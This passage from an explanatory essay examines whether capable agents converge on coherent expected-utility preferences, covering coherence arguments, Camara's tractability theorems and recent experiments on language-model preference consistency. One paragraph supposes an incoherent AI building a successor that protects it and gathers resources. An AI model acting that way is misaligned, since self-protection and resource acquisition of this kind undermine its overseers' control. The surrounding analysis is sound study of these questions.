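Some critics also point out that the activities that make people more capable differ from those that make them more coherent. A person might become more capable by studying, earning money or making influential friends, and more coherent by taking long walks, trying unfamiliar things and thinking about what they have really wanted over the years. Some people spend their lives pursuing inner harmony and accomplish little else. The critics add that children and language models both acquire many tangled habits long before they can examine them.

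Here coherence means having no conflicting drives and keeping the same purposes over time, which is more than the axioms require. An agent can satisfy all four axioms and still want many unrelated things. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that capable agents will have circular preferences, but it gives a reason to doubt that learning about the world automatically makes an agent's preferences consistent. Defenders of the convergence argument reply that coherence is mostly a matter of not undermining one's own goals. They say that highly capable people usually avoid doing so, and that when they fail, someone with similar abilities could not easily have predicted the mistake.

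### Pressure toward coherence

Coherence has some value, even if less than its defenders suppose. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, identifies three ways this value could change AI systems. A system may revise its own preferences to avoid waste, its makers may revise them, or coherent systems may outcompete incoherent ones.

She describes an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for 5 dollars a week, upgrades to a 7-dollar membership that includes morning classes, and then accepts a 1-dollar discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays 6 dollars a week for less than the original membership offered, and wastes at least 52 dollars a year. If the assistant actually prefers better memberships and lower prices, but weighs the two differently each time it compares them, then both it and its makers have a reason to change it. This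 holds even though an observer could defend the purchases as coherent by supposing that the assistant likes agreeing to offers, much as Shah's twitching robot likes to twitch.

Grace also expects the change to be modest, with the agent wanting much the same things as before and wasting less. For example, an agent that treats a red ball as worth anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones is more likely to settle on twelve than to develop an elaborate preference for a particular sequence of trades.

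She does not claim to know how strong the pressure is. People still give inconsistent answers to the Allais problem after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution, and she stresses that an incentive for something does not guarantee that it will happen. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), of which Grace is the primary author, lists conditions that an agent must meet before it will reform itself:

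- It can detect the incoherence.
- The realistic chance of loss is large enough to make the problem a priority.
- The possibility of loss motivates it to become coherent.
- It is able to alter its own preferences.

The third condition is easy to overlook. An agent that values each trade in a circle might conclude that the whole circle is good and see nothing to repair.

Commercial demand could put more pressure on makers to build coherent systems than the threat of exploitation does. Companies want AI systems that can work on a project for days or weeks, and a system that keeps changing its aims will undo its own work. If a system has a 1 percent chance of switching to a conflicting aim at each step, its chance of finishing without a switch is about 90 percent for a 10-step task, 37 percent for a 100-step task, and 0.004 percent for a 1,000-step task. Customers who want longer tasks done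 are in effect paying for a lower rate of switching. They also want systems that strangers can't talk into abandoning a task or emptying a bank account. In *Representation and Agency*, Shea similarly argues that, in agents generally, more sophisticated mechanisms for pursuing goals promote some coherence in behavior.

This demand is mainly for consistency within a task. A programming assistant might prefer one way of organizing code for one customer and the opposite way for another, and satisfy both, even though its preferences across the two projects conflict. Similarly, a company whose board's votes form a cycle can complete a ten-year construction project once it has chosen a site. Reliable work on long tasks is therefore good evidence of steady aims during each task, but much weaker evidence that a system's preferences as a whole satisfy the axioms.

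Self-modification could remove more inconsistencies than customer complaints would, because the system would look for them itself. Omohundro relied on it, but Bales is unsure that advanced systems will modify themselves this way. *Contra "Strong Coherence"* (DragonGod, 2023), a LessWrong post, argues that agents whose values change with context will not turn themselves into maximizers of one fixed utility function. DragonGod asks a critic whether they would take a pill that turned them into such a maximizer. A commenter suggests that agents will resolve only the conflicts they currently care about, since going further would mean overriding preferences they already have.

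Another commenter answers that such agents might build coherent maximizers without modifying themselves, much as people are now building AI. DragonGod replies that nobody knows how to design a capable maximizer, because developers find their systems by a search process such as training. That may be true only for now. An incoherent AI could also avoid Bales's problem with successors by building a successor that protects its maker and gathers resources while the maker decides what it wants. The world would then contain highly coherent agents even though their makers had never become coherent.

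### From some pressure to convergence

Grace and Bales are closer in their conclusions than their arguments suggest. Bales also thinks that considerations of exploitability will put pressure on advanced AI to become more coherent, but he rejects the inference that it will therefore never be exploitable. Supporters of that inference have to show that the pressure continues as incoherence becomes rarer, and that it is stronger than whatever keeps producing new incoherence.

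The first of these is doubtful because an agent will presumably fix its most expensive mistakes first. Suppose every repair costs 100 dollars, and an agent's remaining inconsistencies will cost it 5,000, 400 and 20 dollars. It should repair the first two and leave the third. More computing power might bring the cost of a repair below 20 dollars, but the agent could still have thousands of other inconsistencies that cost a few cents each or nothing.

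To see why new incoherence matters, suppose that an agent removes a fraction *r* of its inconsistencies each month while learning adds *n* new ones. The number stops changing when removals equal additions, which happens at

$$I^*=\frac{n}{r}$$

An agent that removes 10 percent of its inconsistencies a month and acquires 50 new ones will settle at 50 / 0.1 = 500. If it becomes more capable and removes 20 percent a month, but its richer picture of the world adds 100, it will still settle at 500. To converge on coherence, the number of new inconsistencies divided by the repair rate, *n*/*r*, has to fall toward zero as capability grows, so repair has to keep outpacing the growth in complexity that Stanovich and Thorstad describe. Grace's argument gives a reason to think that *r* is above zero, which is enough for some pressure toward coherence but not for convergence.

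Pressure of this kind can look like convergence at first. If the agent that settles at 500 inconsistencies had started with 2,000, it would have about 620 after two years, and anyone measuring it would have seen a large and steady improvement. Only later measurements would show that the improvement had almost stopped.

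## Whether choosing well with limited computation means choosing coherently

Bales argues that the drawbacks of coherence often outweigh its benefits for an agent. The economist Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, proved the stronger claim that, for certain goals, an agent with limited computation must violate the axioms to guarantee itself a reasonable result. Such an agent can get closer to the best achievable payoff without becoming more coherent.

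### Making many decisions at once

Camara studies an agent that makes many decisions together, such as an investor trading in dozens of assets or a shopper in a large store. A menu lists some options for each decision, and each option specifies a payoff in every possible state of the world. The agent picks one option per decision, and any combination is allowed. The agent is coherent if its choices from every menu maximize the expected value of some continuous utility function, even one that barely reflects what the agent wants.

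Camara then adds an axiom of tractability, which requires that an algorithm be able to produce the agent's choices in a time that grows at most polynomially with the length of the menu's description. The axiom is hard to satisfy because a short menu can offer a huge number of combinations. With 30 yes-or-no decisions and 100 states, the menu lists 30 × 2 × 100 = 6,000 payoffs but allows 2^30 combinations, which is more than a billion. The axiom restricts how the agent's choices vary across all the menus it might face, but not what it does with any one menu, since it could have memorized the best answer to that menu.

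A coherent agent can meet this requirement if its utility function is additively separable, meaning that each decision contributes its own part to a sum:

$$u(x_1,\dots,x_n)=u_1(x_1)+\dots+u_n(x_n)$$

Here *x_i* is the payoff from decision *i*, and *u_i* gives the value of that payoff. The agent can make each decision without considering the others, so in the example it compares 60 options instead of a billion combinations. Economists call this narrow choice bracketing.

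Most people seem to bracket narrowly, which means they make each decision without considering the others. *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020) classifies 68 to 78 percent of the participants in its experiments as narrow bracketers and only 6 to 13 percent as people who consider their decisions together.

Bracketing can be a mistake. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people made two choices at the same time. The first was between a sure gain of 240 dollars and a 25 percent chance of gaining 1,000, and the second was between a sure loss of 750 dollars and a 75 percent chance of losing 1,000. Most people took the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25 percent chance of winning 240 dollars and a 75 percent chance of losing 760. The options they rejected give a 25 percent chance of winning 250 dollars and a 75 percent chance of losing 750, which is 10 dollars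 better either way. The popular choices are therefore wrong for anyone who cares about total money, yet they are coherent in Camara's sense because they fit an additively separable utility function that is risk-averse for gains and risk-seeking for losses.

### Which goals a fast, coherent agent can have

Camara's Theorem 1 covers symmetric utility functions, for which swapping the payoffs of two decisions makes no difference, as with income from different assets. If P ≠ NP, an agent that is coherent, tractable and symmetric must have an additively separable utility function. An investor who cares only about total income must therefore be indifferent to risk to maximize expected utility quickly, valuing a second million dollars exactly as much as the first.

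The proof uses the fact that in a separable function, *u*(1,1) + *u*(0,0) equals *u*(1,0) + *u*(0,1). If utility is the larger of two payoffs, the first sum is 1 and the second is 2, so the decisions interact. Whenever a symmetric utility function contains an interaction like this, Camara can build a menu whose best combination solves an NP-hard problem about logical formulas. A fast way to choose from such menus would therefore also solve that problem quickly.

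Theorems 2 and 3 drop the symmetry requirement, so they allow some interactions between choices. For example, a person choosing a city, a winter coat and sunscreen can first decide which coat and sunscreen to buy in each possible city, and then compare the cities. Camara calls this kind of procedure dynamic choice bracketing. It stays fast if the interactions are sparse.

The measure of sparseness is the Hadwiger number of a graph that has a dot for each decision and a line between any two decisions that interact. This number is the size of the largest group of dots, all connected to one another, that can be produced by deleting dots and merging neighboring ones. A utility function is Hadwiger separable if this number grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of *n*, the number of decisions, so that doubling the decisions adds no more than a fixed amount. According to Theorem 3, an agent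 with such a utility function can maximize it in polynomial time, given a limited amount of preparation for each size of menu, and according to Theorem 2, no other coherent agent can do so.

Theorem 3 describes a working algorithm, so it needs no unproved assumption. Theorem 2 assumes a strong form of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, in which 3-SAT takes exponential time even for a machine given a short hint for each input size. In October 2026, AI models found algorithms that solve 3-SAT in less than exponential time without any hint, so the assumption is false and Theorem 2 no longer has a proof.

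A weaker version of the result still holds if no polynomial-time method solves 3-SAT even with a cheat sheet of polynomial length. Camara also considers this assumption, which computer scientists write as NP ⊄ P/poly. It is unproved and somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP. Under this assumption, the Hadwiger number of a coherent, tractable agent's utility function cannot grow as fast as any power of *n*. It is now an open question whether that number can grow faster than the logarithm of *n* but more slowly than every power.

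### A café with three bakers

The conflict between coherence and good results appears when the agent's real goal has too many interactions. Suppose that a café owner expects a rush of customers on one of five days, each equally likely. Three bakers each offer a special delivery schedule, and the owner says yes or no to each:

| Baker | Delivery days if yes | Delivery days if no |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5 |
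| B | 1, 2 | 3 |
| C | 1, 3 | 2 |

A delivery on the day of the rush is worth 1, but a second delivery on that day adds nothing. The owner's utility is therefore the largest payoff from any baker in the state that occurs. The owner maximizes expected utility by having bread on as many days as possible.

Each day has a logical clause that is true if the café has bread that day. For day 2, the clause is "yes to A, or yes to B, or no to C." The owner wants to make as many clauses true as possible, a problem that is NP-hard in general, even if no clause has more than two parts. With three bakers, the owner can check all eight combinations and find that saying no to A and yes to B and C covers all five days. With 100 bakers, there are too many combinations to check.

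A greedy approximation algorithm makes the decisions in order, each time choosing the option that adds the most new days and ignoring later decisions. For baker A, yes adds three days and no adds two, so the algorithm chooses yes. No option for B or C then adds a day, so the café has bread on three days out of five, or 60 percent of the best result.

The greedy method always gets at least half of the best result. Each choice may reduce the most days the café could still cover in total. That loss is at most the number of new days that the option in the best remaining plan would have added, and the greedy choice adds at least as many, so no step loses more than it gains. In the example, the first choice gains three days and lowers the best achievable total from five to three, a loss of two. Over all the steps, the total loss is no greater than the total gain, so the method ends with at least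 half of the best total. Camara extends this guarantee to every goal for which more is never worse and additional payoffs bring diminishing returns.

An agent that brackets its choices has no such guarantee. Suppose an agent must schedule 98 bakers over 100 days. Each baker can deliver either on one day that no other baker covers, or on both day 99 and day 100. A bracketing agent judges each baker's options separately, so it chooses the last two days for all 98 and has bread on only 2 of the 100 days. The greedy agent assigns the first baker to the last two days. Assigning anyone else to those days would add nothing, so it gives each of the other bakers a separate day and has bread on 99 days, the most possible.

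### The trilemma

Theorem 4 generalizes this comparison. If NP ⊄ P/poly, there are goals for which no agent that is both coherent and tractable can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best payoff, however small, once there are enough decisions. The greedy method guarantees half. A coherent, tractable agent can let only a few of its decisions interact, so among enough bakers there is always a large group that it treats separately, and this leads to a poor payoff on a menu like the one with 98 bakers. Camara proves the result for goals such as the square root of total income, and the same argument works for the café. The published proof uses a bound from Theorem 2, but the weaker bound that still holds is enough to reach the same conclusion.

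For these goals, an agent can have any two of the following properties but not all three:

| Agent | Tractable | Coherent | Guaranteed share of the best payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact maximizer | No | Yes | 100% |
| Choice bracketer | Yes | Yes | Falls toward zero as decisions are added |
| Greedy agent | Yes | No | At least 50% |

The greedy agent is incoherent because it gives its first decision absolute priority. If baker A offered 501 days for a yes and 500 for a no, the agent would say yes for the one extra day, even if the other bakers could have covered all 501 and saying yes meant losing 500 days in later decisions. An agent with a continuous utility function would forgo a small enough gain in its first decision to avoid a large loss in a later one. The greedy agent never does, which violates the continuity axiom.

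Other fast methods depart further from the axioms and do better. One that includes random choices guarantees about 63 percent of the best payoff in problems like the café's. Another takes any fast, coherent agent, works out what that agent and the greedy agent would each choose, and keeps whichever choice has the higher expected payoff. It never does worse than the coherent agent and sometimes does better, so the coherent agent is following a dominated strategy. Yet the usual argument for the axioms is that agents who violate them follow dominated strategies. The better agent is incoherent because its ranking of options depends on the menu.

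### How far the result reaches

The trilemma concerns worst-case guarantees, and an agent may rarely meet the worst case. In *Tractable Choice*, Camara discusses a method that finds the best option within a minute in 99 percent of cases but takes a year in the rest. An agent could stop after a minute and settle for a worse option in the remaining 1 percent. Camara accepts that this may be perfectly reasonable, but replies that the standard definition of rationality requires the best choice every time. This reply defends the theorem, but it also suggests that an agent may have to give up very little coherence to do well. The trilemma therefore does little to weaken the claim that agents will resemble expected-utility maximizers in the situations they are likely to meet.

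Whether choosing well with limited computation means choosing coherently also depends on the goal. A company that wants the highest expected profit and does not mind risk has an additively separable goal, so in Camara's model it can be fast, coherent and optimal. The model leaves out shared budgets, which can make even this goal hard to maximize exactly, as the knapsack problem shows. Adding budgets can only reduce the number of goals that a fast agent can maximize, but Camara does not prove a trilemma for problems with shared budgets.

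The greedy agent's violation is hard to see, and the theorem does not measure how large or visible violations are. Ties aside, any finite record of the agent's choices also fits some coherent agent that gives earlier decisions much more weight than later ones, but not infinitely more. Bhardwaj and Chatterjee (2026), in *Decisions over Sequences*, observe that experiments cannot test the continuity axiom, and Bales found no exploitation argument for it. A greedy agent might therefore look coherent to everyone and never lose money through its incoherence.

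An observer who knew the method could still expose an inconsistency by changing the order of the options. If the café owner considers the bakers in the order C, B, A, the greedy method accepts C and B, rejects A, and covers all five days. An agent that makes decisions in whatever order they arrive will therefore choose differently from the same menu on different occasions. A more capable agent could try several orders and keep the best result, which would make its remaining inconsistencies harder to predict. This fits Yudkowsky's claim about apparent coherence better than Omohundro's claim about actual convergence.

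In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) apply Camara's theorems to the assumption that advanced AI will maximize expected utility. They conclude that doing so is not always the best use of limited resources. This follows for the goals the theorems cover. They add that most utility functions are intractable to maximize coherently, but nobody knows whether the goals of real AI systems will be among the intractable ones.

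### Whether partial progress toward coherence helps

A defender of the convergence argument could accept the trilemma and still expect agents to remove one inconsistency at a time, gaining a little with each repair. The theory of the second best, which the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published in 1956, gives a general reason to doubt that this always works. They proved that if one condition for an optimum cannot be met, meeting more of the others can make the result worse. For example, a monopoly that pollutes a river produces less than a competitive industry would. Breaking it up removes one departure from the ideal, but if nobody makes the new companies pay for their pollution, the harm from the extra pollution may exceed the gain to customers.

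Camara's result has the same structure. Limited computation prevents the agent from maximizing its real goal, and satisfying the axioms anyway reduces the café's bread from 99 days to 2. But Lipsey and Lancaster proved only that partial progress can do harm, not that it usually does.

For beliefs, one kind of partial progress toward coherence always helps. Stating this precisely requires a measure of how incoherent an agent is. *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions* (Staffel 2015) compares several. Some use the sure loss that a bookmaker could inflict on the agent, adjusted for the size of the bets, and others use the distance from the agent's probabilities to the nearest coherent ones.

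Consider again the agent that assigns 60 percent to both rain and no rain. One can score the inaccuracy of each probability by its squared distance from the truth, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0, and then add the scores:

| Rain / no rain | Inaccuracy if it rains | Inaccuracy if it stays dry | Sure loss on a pair of one-dollar bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 60% | 0.52 | 0.52 | 20 cents |
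| 55% / 55% | 0.505 | 0.505 | 10 cents |
| 50% / 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | None |
| 60% / 40% | 0.32 | 0.72 | None |

The nearest coherent probabilities are 50 percent each. Moving halfway toward them makes the agent more accurate whatever the weather and halves its sure loss. In 2017 Staffel and Glauber De Bona proved that, for a broad class of accuracy measures, moving any part of the way toward the nearest coherent probabilities always improves accuracy. Konek, in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, describes a stronger result from Staffel's later book, that some such move both improves accuracy and reduces the possible loss to a bookmaker. Konek thinks Staffel's argument needs only a small change.

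The bottom row of the table shows why the direction matters. An agent that changes only its probability for no rain becomes fully coherent, but it will be less accurate than before if the day is dry.

These results are consistent with the theory of the second best. The accuracy score adds up separate scores for each belief, so an agent can correct its beliefs about rain without making its other beliefs less accurate. In the café, the value of each decision depends on the others, so improving one decision can reduce the total value.

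Finding the right direction can also be intractable. Suppose an agent assigns 100 percent probability to every clause of a logical formula. Its probabilities are coherent only if all the clauses can be true together, so even checking for coherence is NP-hard. A limited agent can still correct small groups of related beliefs, such as those about rain, and the gain in accuracy is guaranteed there too. It will remain incoherent in other ways, so it needs a way to learn from evidence despite that. The usual rule for updating beliefs is not defined for incoherent agents. *Updating Incoherent Credences* (De Bona and Staffel, 2021) develops a standard that these agents' plans for updating can meet.

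Thorstad's argument in *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* concerns the methods that produce beliefs. One quick way to judge which of two cities is larger is to go through a list of clues, such as whether a city has an airport, starting with the most reliable. The judge stops at the first clue that favors one city. A more careful judge continues until one city is ahead by two clues. Suppose that three cities have these scores:

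| Clue | City A | City B | City C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The quick judge ranks C first, B second and A third. The careful judge ranks A above B and B above C, but ranks C above A. Using more clues often makes judgments more accurate, but here it also makes them circular. An agent that adopts the better method may therefore become less coherent, and then gain more accuracy by repairing some of the resulting inconsistencies.

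### Calculating the best use of limited computation

None of these results determines how much incoherence a particular agent should tolerate in a particular task. The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths advocate a method for answering such questions about people, called resource-rational analysis. It applies Russell and Subramanian's idea of bounded optimality to the human mind. Researchers specify the problem a person faces, the mental operations available, and the cost of each operation. They then look for the method *h*, among all those the brain can carry out, that maximizes

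$$E[u(\text{result})\mid h]-E[\text{cost}\mid h]$$

The first term is the expected utility of the decision the method produces, and the second is the expected loss of utility from the time and mental effort it uses. Lieder and Griffiths think that evolution and learning have already found good methods for most everyday decisions, so they do not assume that people calculate these terms themselves.

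A simple case is Simon's agent that accepts the first option good enough to meet a standard. Suppose that offers arrive one at a time, that every value from 0 to 1,000 dollars is equally likely, and that evaluating an offer costs *c* dollars. The agent should set its standard *r* at the point where the expected improvement from one more offer equals the cost of evaluating it:

$$\frac{(1000-r)^2}{2000}=c$$

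If an evaluation costs 20 dollars, the agent should accept any offer of at least 800 dollars. It will take an offer of 820 if that comes before one of 950, and take the 950 if the order is reversed, so its choices between the two are inconsistent. If the cost falls to 5 dollars, the minimum acceptable offer rises to 900. At 5 cents it rises to 990, and such reversals can occur only between offers that differ by at most 10 dollars. In this task, cheaper computation makes the agent's choices both better and more consistent, which fits Omohundro's convergence conjecture.

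The café problem is different because each new baker doubles the number of combinations. More computing power lets the owner solve slightly larger cases exactly, but with many more bakers, the best method the owner can run may still be incoherent. The same calculation therefore predicts convergence toward coherence in one task and lasting incoherence in another.

The method's predictions depend on correctly identifying which operations the agent can perform and what resources each one uses, which is difficult even when the agent is a person. Lieder and Griffiths think it is too early to know how close people come to the best use of their resources, and they note that evolution and learning are also limited. Researchers may also revise their assumptions about resource use when a prediction fails, so a match between the model and people's inconsistencies is stronger evidence if the researchers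 fixed those assumptions beforehand.

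## Whether more capable language models have more coherent preferences

Researchers can use language models to test whether agents become more coherent as they become more capable, because the models vary widely in ability and each can answer thousands of questions about its preferences. If agents do become more coherent, circular preferences and other violations of the expected-utility axioms should be rarer in more capable models. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 found this pattern on some measures but not on others. These experiments tested the coherence of preferences, which is distinct from error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variation between repeated attempts.

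### Fitting utilities to forced choices

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models, the newest from late 2024. The researchers used short descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10 percent. Each question presented two outcomes and asked the model to reply "A" or "B" to show which it preferred. The researchers asked each question repeatedly, with the options in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

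They then fitted a utility function to these frequencies. They assumed that the utility of an outcome varies from one answer to the next around an average *μ*, with a standard deviation *σ*. The probability that the language model chooses *x* over *y* is then

$$P(x \succ y)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the gap in utility into a probability. If the two averages are equal, the probability is 50 percent. If *x* has an average of 1, *y* has an average of 0, and both have a standard deviation of 0.5, it is about 92 percent.

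Some utility function fits any behavior, so a good fit to the choices used to estimate it would be little evidence of coherent preferences. Mazeika and colleagues therefore checked whether the fitted utilities predicted comparisons left out of the fit. The predictions were more accurate for larger models.

They also estimated how often three outcomes form a circle. The rate fell sharply with capability, to below 1 percent in the largest models. A model that answered at random would produce a circle 25 percent of the time. More generally, suppose a model has a fixed ranking of three outcomes and gives the answer that matches it with probability *q*. The chance that its three answers form a circle is

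$$q^2(1-q)+q(1-q)^2=q(1-q)$$

Suppose a model ranks outcomes consistently but sometimes slips when comparing two of them and chooses the one it ranks lower. If it slips independently in one comparison out of ten, 9 percent of sets of three outcomes will form a cycle, in which it chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. If it slips in one out of a hundred, about 1 percent will. Larger models may therefore show fewer cycles just because they slip less often, even if their underlying preferences are no better ordered than those of smaller models. Even a low rate can leave many cycles, because 500 outcomes form about 20.7 million sets of three, and 1 percent of those is about 207,000.

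The researchers measured completeness by how decisively a model chose. Larger models had stronger preferences and answered more consistently when the order of the options changed. But the completeness axiom permits indifference, so a decisive agent is no closer to satisfying it than one that is indifferent between the options.

Their test with gambles comes closer to testing expected-utility theory as a whole. If receiving 100 dollars has a fitted utility of 2 and receiving nothing has a utility of 0, then a 50 percent chance of 100 dollars should have a utility of 1. The researchers estimated each gamble's utility from the model's choices and compared it with this expected value. The average gap was smaller in models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. This was also true for uncertain events, such as an election, where the model had to judge the probabilities itself.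 This result supports the convergence argument more than the others do, because the fitting method does not force a gamble's utility to match its expected value.

However, more capable models came closer to hyperbolic discounting, a pattern of choices over time that is also common among people and can waste money. Mazeika and colleagues tested this by offering models 1,000 dollars now or a different sum after a delay of 1 to 60 months. Suppose an agent values a reward *n* months away at 1/(1 + 0.1*n*) of its face value. It takes 1,000 dollars today over 1,090 dollars in a month, because 1,090/1.1 is about 991. But it prefers 1,090 dollars in 13 months to 1,000 dollars in 12 months, because 1,090/2.3 is about 474 and 1,000/2.2 is about 455. If it applies the same formula a year later, it will want to switch to the 1,000 dollars. It might pay for the later reward and then pay again to get the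 earlier one, much like the agent with the switch in the Allais example. The four axioms do not cover timing, but optimization pressure should remove this kind of waste too.

### Choices that models have to carry out

When a language model is asked which objects it would like, it never receives them, so its choices have no consequences. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave each choice a consequence by making the model do the task it picked. They tested 20 models from 10 providers and measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a benchmark on which these models scored from 12 to 57. In one experiment, the models chose between questions of the kind people ask on Quora, and then answered the one they chose. In another, they chose between professional tasks from GDPval, a benchmark that covers 44 occupations, and then began the work.

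Circular preferences among the Quora questions became rarer as models became more capable, with a correlation of −0.67, where −1 is a perfect downward relationship and 0 is none. When Wang and colleagues replaced the capability index with each of six other measures, including a model's release date, the correlation ranged from −0.64 to −0.82. More capable models also had stronger preferences on both sets of tasks. The trend Mazeika and colleagues found therefore does not depend on imaginary outcomes.

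### Position bias and irrelevant options

Part of the trend comes from position bias, a tendency to choose an option because of where it appears in the question. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the weaker models in the study, favored whichever GDPval task came first. When two tasks were equally preferred, the odds that it would choose the first were 257 to 1. If researchers shuffle the order, a model that always picks the first option is in effect choosing at random, so its choices will be circular in about a quarter of all sets of three tasks.

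Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis without the models that had a strong position bias, meaning at least a 76 percent chance of choosing one position when the options were equally attractive. The Quora correlation weakened from −0.67 to −0.60, with 14 models left. With 13 models left, the GDPval correlation was only −0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance. The researchers prefer the unfiltered results, because choices that depend on the order of the options are incoherent whatever their cause. This is reasonable if the question is whether a model's behavior satisfies the axioms. But some of the improvement may then come from more capable models paying equal attention to both options, rather than ranking tasks more consistently.

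When comparing outcomes they barely distinguished, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B", whichever outcome had that letter. Mazeika and colleagues treat this habit as indifference. They average over both orders, which turns such answers into a 50–50 preference, and the fitted utilities then predict other choices better. The same habit can increase the number of circular preferences found in a study that doesn't treat it as indifference.

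Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measured position bias directly. They gave 12 models choices between investments, each with an expected return and a level of risk, and did not let the models reason before answering. They scored the models on six diagnostics:

- Completeness: the model answers with one of the letters on offer. This is much weaker than the axiom of the same name.
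- Reflexivity: it is equally likely to choose either of two identical investments.
- Monotonicity: it favors an investment with a higher return and lower risk.
- Transitivity: its choices among three investments do not form a circle.
- Continuity: as one investment gradually improves, the model passes through a point of indifference between it and another.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: adding a clearly worse third investment does not change the odds between the original two. This differs from the independence axiom, which concerns gambles.

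Every model had a perfect score of 1 on monotonicity and continuity, and most were close to 1 on transitivity. Scores on reflexivity and irrelevant alternatives were much lower. Three pairs of models from the same developers show how they changed with size:

| Smaller and larger model | Transitivity | Reflexivity | Irrelevant alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | 0.994, 1.000 | 0.836, 0.269 | 0.920, 0.763 |
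| Qwen 3 8B and 14B | 0.957, 0.983 | 0.014, 0.001 | 0.644, 0.322 |
| GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o | 1.000, 1.000 | 0.008, 0.009 | 0.586, 0.301 |

The larger model did at least as well on transitivity in each pair but worse on irrelevant alternatives. The lower scores are not clear evidence against convergence, because the index penalizes decisive models. Suppose a third investment raises a model's chance of choosing the better of the original two from 98.2 to 99.8 percent. The model scores only 0.20, although its behavior has hardly changed. If the chance instead falls from 52.5 to 47.5 percent, the model scores 0.90, although its preference has reversed. This may explain the lower scores of the larger Llama and Qwen models, which did choose more decisively, but GPT-4o was no more decisive than GPT-4o mini.

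The incoherence behind the low reflexivity scores does little harm by itself. As Buchanan and Foster point out, a model that always picks the first of two identical investments ends up with the same investment either way. This incoherence is predictable, but Yudkowsky's argument allows capable agents to keep predictable incoherences that do no harm. Position bias becomes harmful when it determines the choice between options that differ slightly.

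### Making one option steadily better

In *Incoherent Values*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether models' preferences extend sensibly to new versions of the outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues had used. They built 100 ladders, each with seven statements that varied the quality or severity of a single feature. A ladder about an illness, for example, might run from slight relief to complete recovery. They compared every statement with the same 30 other outcomes, repeating each comparison 20 times.

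As a statement improves, a coherent model should choose it over a given alternative at least as often as before. Suppose a model prefers complete recovery to partial recovery. If it also prefers partial recovery to a horse, and a horse to complete recovery, its preferences are circular. Each model produced 100 × 30 = 3,000 sequences of seven choice rates, and its score was the percentage of sequences in which the rate never fell. The researchers tested six models with reasoning (writing out intermediate steps before answering) switched both off and on:

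| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

GPT-5.4-Mini scored higher than the larger GPT-5.4 in both conditions. Even Llama 3.1 8B, a small model without a reasoning mode, scored 60.0 percent. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning matters more than size. They suggest that distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one, may make the small model more consistent, but they did not test this.

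When GPT-5.4 compared two statements from the same ladder directly, with reasoning on, it chose the better one 99.4 percent of the time. Its choices contradicted this order only when it compared each statement with something else, so the failures do not come from confusion about which statement is better.

The score exaggerates small differences, though, because a sequence counts as a failure if the choice rate dips even once. If the six steps in a sequence were independent, a score of 58.6 percent would mean that the choice rate held steady or rose at about 91 percent of steps, and a score of 74.3 percent would mean that it did so at about 95 percent.

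A model can also pass by rejecting all seven statements on the ladder every time, because its choice rate then stays at zero and never falls. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but its choice rates were flat, and clear upward trends were less common in its sequences than in any other model's. Reasoning also made clear upward trends less common in all three sizes of GPT-5.4, so some of the gain from reasoning may come from all-or-nothing choices rather than finer judgment. A flat sequence can be coherent, since a model may sensibly prefer the alternative to every statement on the ladder, but it tests coherence only weakly.

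### Whether preferences affect a model's work

If a model is an as-if maximizer, its preferences should influence more than its answers to questions about preferences. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether a model's preferences influence how well it works. They fitted utilities for seven models by Mazeika and colleagues' method, using outcomes such as saving the lives of people from different countries. The utilities predicted 94.4 percent of the choices left out of the fit.

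Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports, and translations for an imaginary competition. In the prompt, a sponsor promised to fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. A panel of other language models compared the entries without seeing the sponsor's promise.

Essays written for a promised outcome that the model ranked highly beat essays written for one it ranked low in 51.2 percent of comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. Letting the models reason before writing made no difference. Essays from models explicitly told to try hard won 76.8 percent of comparisons with essays from models that were not, so the models could do better work and the judges could recognize it. Some promised outcomes did affect the models' work, which got worse when the sponsor was going to fund something harmful.

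These results are hard to reconcile with maximizing the fitted utilities. If effort lowers the model's utility, it should work harder for a prize it values more. If effort doesn't lower its utility, it should already do its best for any prize it values, and an instruction to try harder should not help. The models may not have believed the sponsor existed, in which case the prizes gave them no reason to work harder. Even then, a model's stated ranking would be a poor guide to its behavior in such situations.

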